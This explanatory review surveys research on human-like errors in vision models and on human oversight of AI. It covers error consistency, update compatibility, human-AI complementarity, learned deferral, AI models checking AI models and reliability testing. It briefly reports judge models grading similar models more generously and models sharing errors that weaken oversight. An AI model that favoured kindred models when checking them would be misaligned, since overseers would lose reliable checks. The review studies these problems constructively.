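Wolff and colleagues raised CLIP's error consistency with people, without retraining it, by removing fine detail from the pictures they gave it. The previous best score belonged to the image generator Imagen, and other researchers had suggested that learning to generate pictures, rather than just label them, had made its errors more human. But Imagen also loses fine detail, because it shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, so they tested the effect of that loss on CLIP, which is not a generator. In the table, "shape choices" are the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

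| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape choices | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

CLIP's weights were identical in all three rows. It had evidently learned to use both outlines and fine texture, and blurring the picture left little but the outlines. A model's errors therefore depend on its input as well as its training, and engineers can make its behaviour more human by removing information that people don't use. A human-likeness score also applies to a model together with its image processing, so a new camera or a different compression setting might change where a model fails even if the model itself stays the same.

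Wolff and colleagues attribute the improvement to a similarity between blurring and human vision. People in the benchmark saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and at such short exposures the eye and early visual processing lose fine detail much as a blur does. A filter built from published measurements of human sensitivity to detail raised CLIP's score to 0.365. This is a useful check because the measurements date from 1979, whereas the researchers picked the best blur using the same benchmark they report.

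Blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy by 6 percentage points, to exactly the human level. Some of the gain in consistency may come simply from matching human accuracy. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on the benchmark is 0.674, which a model could reach only with an accuracy of about 67%. The blurred model also resembles a person who has had only a glimpse. Supervisors can usually look for longer, which makes human vision act less like a blur, but the researchers didn't test that case.

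### Whether more human-like models are easier to oversee

These corrections arguably help oversight. Xu and colleagues found that people's errors on distorted pictures predict other people's answers better than they predict any model's, so a model that erred as people do should be easier to anticipate. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, a press release about the retrained models, says they make AI "less of a 'black box'".

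No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether such a correction makes a model's failures easier for people to foresee. A direct test would show people new pictures and measure how many of the model's failures they foresee before and after the correction. The retraining study came nearest by comparing judgements of similarity. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, people rated the 200 pairs of pictures on which a retrained model and a comparison model disagreed most, and their ratings favoured the retrained one. This shows that the retrained model's similarity judgements agree with people's, but people can still be surprised by its mistakes.

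The best indirect evidence comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They extracted features from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants studied pictures in which a feature was strong, then either clicked where they thought it would appear in a new picture or described it in words. The features were easier to understand in models that group objects into broad categories as people do, the level at which retraining brought the largest gains. Neither agreement with people on finer judgements nor accuracy on other tasks made such a difference. This is a correlation across only six models, so one unusual model could change it, and participants predicted where a feature would be active, not whether the model's answer would be wrong. Participants also judged their own understanding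 poorly, as they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking task.

Building a model around familiar human concepts can make people trust it too much. A concept bottleneck model scores a list of named concepts and then calculates its answer from those scores, so a user can correct a concept and get a new answer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see the concepts but not correct them agreed with the model 81% of the time, 11 percentage points above its accuracy. Among experts who could correct the concepts, agreement started 4 points below the model's accuracy and rose by almost 13 points after they made corrections. Laypeople also agreed with the model more after correcting it, but their accuracy improved only when the model was poor.

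Being more human-like doesn't make a model much more secure either. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models and found only a weak correlation between their average similarity to human vision and their resistance to adversarial images. Some individual measures predicted resistance well, particularly those concerning texture and shape.

### Updates that put users' knowledge out of date

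Correcting a model can also harm oversight if it moves the errors to cases where people have learned to trust the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

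In one experiment, people played a game in which they learned when a simulated AI misjudges whether objects are defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and declining earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time for 75 rounds and 85% for the next 75. Some players got an update that only removed errors. For example, an AI that had failed on all blue squares now failed only on small blue squares. These players' results improved. Others got an update that introduced new errors, and they did worse than if the AI had never improved.

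A player who knows the model's old error pattern perfectly accepts the 80 correct recommendations in every 100 and earns $3.20. If all 15 errors after the update fall on objects where she has learned to trust the model, and she doesn't change her habits, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

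$$C = \frac{\text{number of cases that both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update adds no errors. Simple models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans always performed better when trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. None of the data were images, and the scores may exaggerate the usual disruption because updates in practice rarely start from a model trained on 200 examples.

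Their remedy is to add a second term to the training loss:

$$L_c = L + \lambda \cdot D$$

$D$ equals the ordinary loss $L$ on examples that the old model got right and zero on the rest, so a new error is weighted $1+\lambda$ times as heavily as one the old model also made. The developer needs only the old model's answers on the training data. A moderate $\lambda$ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a very high compatibility score reduced accuracy substantially. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted the loss to individual users and improved this trade-off by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

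Hardening a classifier, retraining it on human judgements and blurring its input are all updates in this sense, even though the blur changes no weights. Each could make a model more human on average and still introduce errors on images where users had learned to rely on it. Developers can calculate $C$ before releasing an update without recruiting participants, but the score weights every new error equally, including errors on images where users never trusted the model.

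## Combining people and models that make different errors

Making a model err as people do has a drawback, because a person and a model that fail on the same images can't correct each other. The third reply to the argument about oversight therefore treats different errors as an advantage. Researchers use "error diversity" for the degree to which two judges fail on different cases, and "complementarity" for when a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone.

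### What different errors are worth

Suppose two judges label the same images, with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both fail on a share $B$ of the images. If their failures are unrelated, $B$ is $e_1e_2$. The correlation between their failures, phi, measures how far $B$ departs from that:

$$\phi = \frac{B - e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

The denominator scales the result so that two judges who fail on exactly the same images have a phi of 1. Rearranging gives

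$$B = e_1e_2 + \phi\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

A referee who always picked the right answer when at least one judge had it would fail only on the share $B$ of cases that both judges get wrong. The pair's maximum accuracy is therefore $1-B$.

For two judges who are each right 90% of the time, $e_1e_2$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)e_2(1-e_2)}$ is 0.09. The ceiling on their combined accuracy is 99% if phi is 0, 95.4% if phi is 0.4, and 93.6% if phi is 0.6. The second judge could correct 9, 5.4 or 3.6, respectively, of the ten errors the first makes in every hundred images.

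When the two judges are equally accurate, phi equals kappa, so measurements of error consistency can be used directly in the formula. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of images and their kappa is 0.25, the ceiling is 92%. When their accuracies differ, phi and kappa also differ, and phi is the correct value for the formula.

### Knowing whom to believe

Real teams have no such referee, so someone has to decide whom to believe on each image without knowing the right answer. Two 90% judges with a phi of 0.4 are both right on 84.6% of images, and exactly one of them is right on another 10.8%. Choosing between them by coin toss in those cases gives an overall accuracy of 90%, the same as either judge alone. Choosing the right judge in three out of four of those cases gives 92.7%.

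The task is harder when one judge is better, because always following that judge gives the right answer in most of these cases. The table shows how often a team must pick the right judge just to match the better one, for a person who is right 90% of the time and a phi of 0.2.

| Model's accuracy | Ceiling for the pair | Share of one-right cases the team must settle correctly to match the better judge |
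|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 50% |
| 95% | 98.2% | 72% |
| 98% | 99.0% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 97% |

A supervisor who overrules a 99% accurate model therefore makes the team worse unless she is almost always right about when to do it. A good record doesn't show her whether to trust herself or the model on the next case. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers can establish complementarity only afterwards, when they know the right answers.

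### How real teams have done

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
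| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row describes a weak achievement. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) notes, people can beat their own unaided performance by following an AI that is more accurate than they are. On average, the experimenters would have got better results by using only the people or only the AI, whichever was better.

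The last two rows fit the arithmetic above. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so the person also had to judge when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at making that judgment. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for several tasks. When classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the team 90%. If their errors were unrelated, the ceiling would have been about 95%, so the team got most of the available gain. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55% and the team 69%, against a ceiling of about 88% on the same assumption.

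The results varied greatly between experiments, all of which predate the current generation of models. The loss appeared only in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as labelling an image ($g$ = −0.27). Tasks where people created something showed a small gain that may be due to chance.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. But *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), which reanalyses all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, finds that few of the experiments gave people much chance to learn. Teamwork was somewhat better in experiments where participants were told whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between different experiments,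 so other differences between them could explain the results, but the results are consistent with the evidence that feedback helps people learn where a model fails.

### Weighing confidence

One way to choose between two judges is to compare how confident they are. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks sorted the same 4,800 photographs and gave a probability for every category.

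The researchers then wrote a program to combine one person's answer with one network's. From pictures with known labels, the program learned how reliable a person's "high" confidence and a network's probability of 0.9 each were, and how closely the person's confidence tended to match the network's. For a new picture, it calculated the most likely label. If a person hesitantly says "bear" and a network gives "oven" a probability near 1, the program will usually choose "oven".

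The next table shows how often the combined answer was right, depending on what information the program had besides the two labels. The last row adds a correction for the categories that people and networks typically confuse.

| What the program also knew | Least distorted pictures | Most distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| The person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| The network's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
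| Both | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Both, plus typical confusions | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Confidence helped most on the hardest pictures. The network's confidence helped more than the person's, probably because the network rated all 16 categories while the person rated only their own answer.

Steyvers and colleagues set a different test of success from Vaccaro and colleagues. They asked whether a person paired with a network beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. For normally distributed evidence, they show that a pair's accuracy rises with

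$$r = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $a_H$ and $a_M$ are the average strength of the person's and the network's evidence for the right label, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in that evidence, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. For two judges of the same kind this reduces to $\frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$. The program inferred a correlation of roughly 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. (These are correlations between hidden scores, not between failures, so they can't replace phi in the ceiling formula.)

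The formula shows how similar in skill the person and the network have to be. For their prediction across all the conditions, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. With those values and equal noise, a network adds more than a second person would only if its evidence is at least about 79% as strong as the first person's. A person adds more than a second network would only if their evidence is at least about 72% as strong as the first network's. AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, often fell below the 79% threshold.

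Confidence weighting also requires that confidence track accuracy. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) gives two conditions for a useful team: its members are right more often when they are more confident, and they make errors on different items. People and language models met both conditions when they had to tell the real summary of a neuroscience study from an altered one. A vision model that labels a meaningless pattern with more than 99% confidence fails the first condition. A program that weights answers by confidence would then favor the model's answer in a case where the person could have corrected it.

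### Learning when to defer

Engineers can also train a program to decide whether to use the model's answer or a person's, rather than relying on stated confidence. This approach is called learned deferral. The program is trained on past cases that include the person's answer, the model's answer and the truth, and it learns to predict which of the two will be right. On a new case, it either keeps the model's answer or passes the case to a person. In principle, it could learn that a cattle detector fails on sand even if no one knows why, provided that the past cases include cattle on sand. Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best combination of model and deferral rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance of the problem quickly.

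The most recent large test used text rather than images. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 questions of the kind that people who oversee AI systems have to answer, such as whether a model is lying or whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They chose tasks that models often get wrong. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

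No method they tried came near that. For each of 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing, they tried up to three simple rules for choosing between the person and the model. Even when they picked the best rule for every combination with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two alone. Programs trained on which of the two had been right in the past, a basic form of learned deferral, gave inconsistent gains.

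Weak confidence signals were part of the problem. Claude Sonnet's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% for Google's Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement among the three people.

### A claimed limit on complementarity

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have proved exactly when a team can succeed. According to their theorem, there is a threshold for the correlation between two judges' errors. Below it some way of combining their answers beats the better judge, and at or above it none does. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

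- Each decision has only two possible answers, though a further formula extends the threshold to more.
- Each judge's evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread whichever answer is right, and this evidence determines the judge's confidence.
- The team uses only the two answers and the two confidence levels. If the judges talk and arrive at a new answer, the theorem doesn't apply.
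- The explicit formula for the threshold holds only for judges who do little better than guessing.

The last assumption rules out most systems anyone would deploy. For two judges with the same accuracy $a$, the published formula for the error correlation threshold reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$. This gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy, but above about 62% accuracy the threshold exceeds 1, so every possible correlation falls below it. The paper nevertheless says that two 80%-accurate judges need an error correlation below 0.8.

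The impossibility claim also conflicts with the formula from Steyvers and colleagues, which assumes that the two judges' evidence is jointly normal. Under that assumption, the ideal combination of two equally skilled judges beats either one whenever $\rho$ is below 1. If the judges differ in skill, the gain disappears only when the weaker judge's evidence is exactly $\rho$ times as strong as the other's. The gain may be tiny, but there is no broad region in which it is impossible.

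Guo and colleagues also tested their threshold on 4,000 human-model pairs from Steyvers and colleagues' data. Pairs below it gained 4.2% on average, while those at or above it gained 0.3%, which could be chance. This is reasonable evidence that overlapping errors leave little to gain, though not that gains are impossible. The simple ceiling formula, which needs none of these assumptions, also predicts this pattern.

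### Catching a bizarre error

Error diversity makes selective checking less effective, but it helps a supervisor who is willing to repeat the model's work. In the earlier example with a kappa of 0.25, a person who checked only the images she found hard could catch 8 of the model's 20 failures. If she labeled all 100 images before seeing the model's answers, the other 12 would show up as disagreements. With a kappa of 0.5, selective checking could catch 12 failures, and the other 8 would show up as disagreements.

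When a person looks again at an image that she and a model labelled differently, the model's bizarre errors are the easiest to settle. She looks at the beach photo a second time and still sees a cow. Steyvers and colleagues show pictures of cars, cats and bears that all six people labelled correctly with high confidence, while at most one of the five networks was right. They also show pictures that at least four networks and at most one person got right, and there the people's confidence was low. In these hand-picked examples, a person's confidence was a good sign of whether to believe the person or the networks.

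That advantage disappears if she never sees the image. A farmer who receives only a count of his cattle can't notice that the system left out the animals on the sand.

It also shrinks if she sees the model's answer before forming her own. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In one, a model offered three possible answers in random order, with reasons for each. In the other, it split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table shows how often people correctly answered questions that the model got wrong on its own.

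| Kind of help | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question split into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People's accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but the help made their errors more like the model's and they corrected fewer of its mistakes, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and the tasks were in text. But Glasgow and colleagues found that people who saw a classifier's nearest-neighbour images also became worse at labelling photographs.

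Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer first, or showing them evidence without the model's answer. Either would keep the person's judgment independent, but the person would then have to do the whole task. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a gain in accuracy that depends on constant monitoring may only move the burden onto users.

Neither remedy helps if the human reviewer can't see the cue the model uses. Mouton and colleagues found that fragile patterns in tissue slides make a classifier more accurate. Suppose such a classifier reports a tumour where a pathologist sees healthy tissue. She can't tell whether it has detected a real property of the tissue or an artefact of the scanner. If she overrules it in every such case, she rejects its unexpected correct findings along with its strange errors.

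### Models that check models

Using a second model as the checker would save human labour, but it is only worthwhile if the two models fail on different cases. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between errors (phi) was 0.41 for people and a model and 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini. If two judges are each right 90% of the time, a perfect referee who picks the right answer whenever either judge gives it would score roughly 95.4% at the first correlation and 93.6% at the second. On Shi and colleagues' test questions, such a referee would have scored 78.1% to 79.1% with people and a model, and 74.9% with the two models. These results compare three people's combined answer with a single model's, and they cover only one pair of models.

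Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied many more models, again with text. They adapted kappa to use the probability each model gives to each option, and to count two models as agreeing only to the extent that they give the same answer, right or wrong. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, a second model will become a weaker check on the first as the first one's errors become harder for people to spot.

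Models also graded similar models more generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy. The study can't show that similarity causes the generosity, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

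Vision-language models share failures too. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 of them on 522 questions about pictures and videos that people answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. They sorted 8,573 failures into eleven causes, such as missing a decisive detail or misjudging size. On questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models did so for the same cause. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a question about a parking space mostly leads to errors about size. Models that failed for the same cause also didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer.

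In the same study, Claude Opus 5 marked the answers using a reference answer and a list of criteria for each question. It did not favour its own answers, and it agreed with judges from two other companies on over 95% of all the answers. Written criteria seem to reduce bias in a model judge, but someone has to know the right answer to write them.

On questions like these, a person is a much better check than the criteria-free model judges. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Even if every human error fell on a question the model also missed, people would still be right on about 85% of the model's failures. A person would also gain little from the model, because she would already be right 93% of the time. However, the benchmark kept only questions on which all reviewers agreed, so people were bound to do well.

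## Trust based on human-like errors or on measured reliability

A supervisor who doesn't redo a model's work has to accept some of its answers unchecked. She might do so because the model makes mistakes on the same images as people, which lets her look at an image and judge whether a mistake is likely. She might also do so because the model has made almost no mistakes in testing, in which case she may not need to foresee them.

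### The case for human-like errors

Schneier and Sanders propose two ways to address the mismatch between AI errors and institutional safeguards designed for human errors. Developers could make AI errors more human, for example by training models with heavier penalties for mistakes that people find unintelligible. They could also invent safeguards for strange errors, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. This only takes more computing time with a model, whereas people won't tolerate such repetition.

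Mineault and colleagues argue that the kind of failure matters as well as the number. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, ten times each, to write a web app for practising three chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code for the board and pieces, but they often set up positions that the rules of chess don't allow. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would at least have checked that the endgames worked. Mineault and colleagues think such "alien" failures make AI hard to integrate into human social networks. They propose training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain recordings, but say it is an open question whether this would work.

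Many safeguards against human error work without anyone knowing where errors will occur. A nurse who counts the surgical instruments will notice a missing clamp whatever the reason for its absence. Two people who label every scan independently would likewise catch many of a model's strange errors, but they would have to do all the labeling themselves. Other safeguards address specific human weaknesses and don't help with machines. Casinos, for example, rotate dealers because tired people make mistakes.

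Vision models' errors may also be less scattered than Schneier and Sanders think language models' errors are. The vision-language models that Hong and colleagues tested mostly failed on the same spirals each time. A person can learn such a pattern, but asking the model again would often produce the same wrong answer. Rewording the question might help more than repeating it.

A model's failures can also be predictable without being human-like. Mineault and colleagues mention notable progress in building systems that predict when other systems will succeed. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, a small network predicted a model's successes and failures better than people who had practised on 50 images. But such a predictor learns from past images, so it may do badly on new kinds of image too.

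### The case for measured reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask how researchers can be justified in believing a computer simulation that has far too many steps for anyone to check. Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

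The theory requires more than a good score, however. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation, which check that a program calculates what its designers intended and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

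A researcher who relies on a vision classifier must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, and some of the possible reasons are weak. Nobody has specified what the network should calculate to recognise a cow, so there is little to verify beyond the code. Agreement between models is weak evidence of reliability when the models share errors. The case for reliability therefore rests mostly on validation and the classifier's track record.

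Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and gives an example of why a high score isn't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes from people without convictions. It scored 0.954 on a measure of the chance of ranking a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other. (Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, which is slightly different.) When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original score didn't come from memorising the photographs. Durán still holds that the network's output, however accurate, doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal, because sound scientific practice is also needed. A shortcut could also produce such a score, since Wu and Zhang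 tried to rule out differences in lighting, angle and clothing but could rule out only the differences they thought of.

### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar position for medicine in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarises his argument before disputing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. He argues that in such cases careful evidence that the treatment works is what matters. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", unless we have concrete assurance that some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. He would limit each system to the specific tasks for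 which tests have confirmed its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate label doesn't guarantee a better outcome, because the outcome also depends on what clinicians do with the label. Experts sometimes reject advice that would help, and they do so more often when they find the system opaque. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of opaque ones. If she is right, choosing an interpretable model would often sacrifice little accuracy.

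London can accept much of this. He also wants trials that compare a system with standard care and measure patients' health, and such trials would include the harm done when doctors ignore good advice. Ferrario and colleagues take a similar approach within reliabilism, treating the person and the AI together as the process whose reliability matters. But they warn that a team's good average results can hide failures in particular groups of patients.

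Other critics focus on what clinicians owe their patients. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain their decisions provide worse care even if the AI is reliable. He would allow opaque systems only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose answers the doctor can check independently. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A lower error rate would not answer either objection. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, but the experiments with heat maps show that such explanations can also mislead.

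The comparison with drugs is weaker for vision because a classifier's input changes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner, while aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. When a patient differs from the people in a drug trial, a doctor can also use some knowledge of the body to guess whether the drug will still work, but she has no comparable knowledge of a classifier that uses cues people can't see.

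### Reliable at what?

Reliabilism seems to imply that a doctor who disagrees with a system should defer to it if it is more reliable, but Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that the answer can depend on the group of patients. Suppose a system is right for 95% of all patients and a doctor for 93%, but for one tenth of patients the system is right 80% of the time and the doctor 92%. The doctor should defer except for that tenth, but she can do this only if somebody has measured reliability for that tenth separately. This is a version of what epistemologists call the generality problem, in which a process can be reliable under one description ("labelling photographs") and unreliable under another ("labelling cows on sand").

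*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model can still fail to give its users knowledge, and uses the idea of safety to connect this to distribution shift. In epistemology, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. A classifier that recognises cows by grass, and has only been given images of pastures, can have an excellent record and correctly label a cow in a field. But the label would have been wrong if the cow had been on a beach.

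### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the images it will meet, and testers draw $n$ of those images at random. The chance that the test turns up no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

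After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. Engineers can reduce this number if they can prove that the program is correct on most inputs. If a proof covers 99.9% of cases, they only need to show a failure rate of at most one in a million on the rest, which takes about three million runs. Engineers mostly can't do this for vision models, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes something a cow.

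The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand frames from ten car journeys contain much less information than 3,000 frames from different journeys. The bound further assumes that developers chose the model and its operating point, the score at which it switches from "no" to "yes", before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that results can look too good if testers choose the operating point after seeing the data. Trying many models has a similar effect. If a developer tests 20 models that each fail on 0.1% of images, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass 3,000 trials without a failure.

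### Where the proof stops

Suppose a model always fails on one type of image and is correct on all others. The next table shows how often it would pass a test of 3,000 random images.

| Share of images that belong to the type | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|
| 1% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.03% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 74% |

These passes are all consistent with the bound, since a model that fails only on a type making up 0.01% of images has a failure rate of 0.01%. But if the mix of images changes and that type grows to 5% of the images in use, the model fails on 5% of them, fifty times the 0.1% that the test seemed to guarantee.

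In general, if images of type $k$ make up a share $s_k$ of the total and the model fails on a share $e_k$ of them, its overall failure rate is

$$\sum_k s_k\, e_k$$

A test on random images bounds the failure rate for the mix of image types in the test. If no type becomes more than $m$ times as common in use, the failure rate can't grow by more than a factor of $m$. With $m = 50$, a bound of 0.1% becomes 5%. The test sets no bound on failures from types that were absent from its image source.

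The conditions in which a system is used often change. Beery and colleagues' animal classifier had more than twice the error rate at new camera sites. Hatherley describes hospitals that change their record software, neighbourhoods whose population changes, and a celebrity's diagnosis that leads many more people to be checked for a rare disease. Updates can also make earlier tests less useful. If two hospitals each retrain a system on their own patients, they end up with different models, and testing one no longer measures the reliability of the other.

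Testers can guard against this by testing each type of image separately. If a system makes no errors on 300 images of cows on sand, they can be 95% sure that its failure rate on that type is at most 1%, however common the type becomes. To be 95% sure of the same limit for twenty types at once, they need about 600 error-free images of each. But testers have to think of a type before they can test it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that nobody can fully describe the range of inputs for a system as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Mileage records have the same limit, as they cover only the conditions in which the cars drove. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) defends judging tools by their performance, and it calls a tool reliable only "under some specified range of conditions".

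### What human-like errors would add

If a model made errors like a supervisor's, she could get some idea of how it would handle new types of image outside the tested range by asking whether she finds them hard. She would expect it to do well on a clear photograph of a cow on sand and badly in thick fog, before anyone had labelled any test images. Testers could use the same judgement to decide which types need their own 300 images.

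This guide is only as good as people's judgement in the untested conditions. That judgement is probably quite good for animals and street scenes, but it is worse for scans from a new kind of machine, where a radiologist may not know which details she is missing. A model with human-like errors would also tend to be wrong in the cases she unknowingly gets wrong, so she would have no reason to check its answer.

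Researchers have to test whether a model's errors are human-like, and the result may not hold in new conditions. Xu and colleagues found that convolutional networks erred somewhat like people on mildly distorted pictures, but the resemblance almost vanished on severely distorted ones. A supervisor who assumes that a model will keep making human-like errors in untested conditions is extrapolating from a test, just like one who assumes that its failure rate will stay low.

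Making a model more human-like can also make it less accurate. Suppose a human-like model fails on 1% of images in ways that people can foresee, and another model fails on 0.1% in ways that nobody can. As long as the mix of images stays the same, the human-like model is the better choice only if its supervisor catches more than 90% of its failures. The case for the human-like model is stronger if the mix is likely to change in ways that people would recognise as difficult.

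### European law asks for both

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article doesn't require the system's errors to resemble human ones. A developer could instead document the kinds of image on which the system fails, if the developer knows them.

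Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life and, where appropriate, protection against adversarial images. It sets no numerical threshold, but developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A developer could state a very low error rate and still leave an overseer without the understanding of the system's limitations that Article 14 is meant to ensure.

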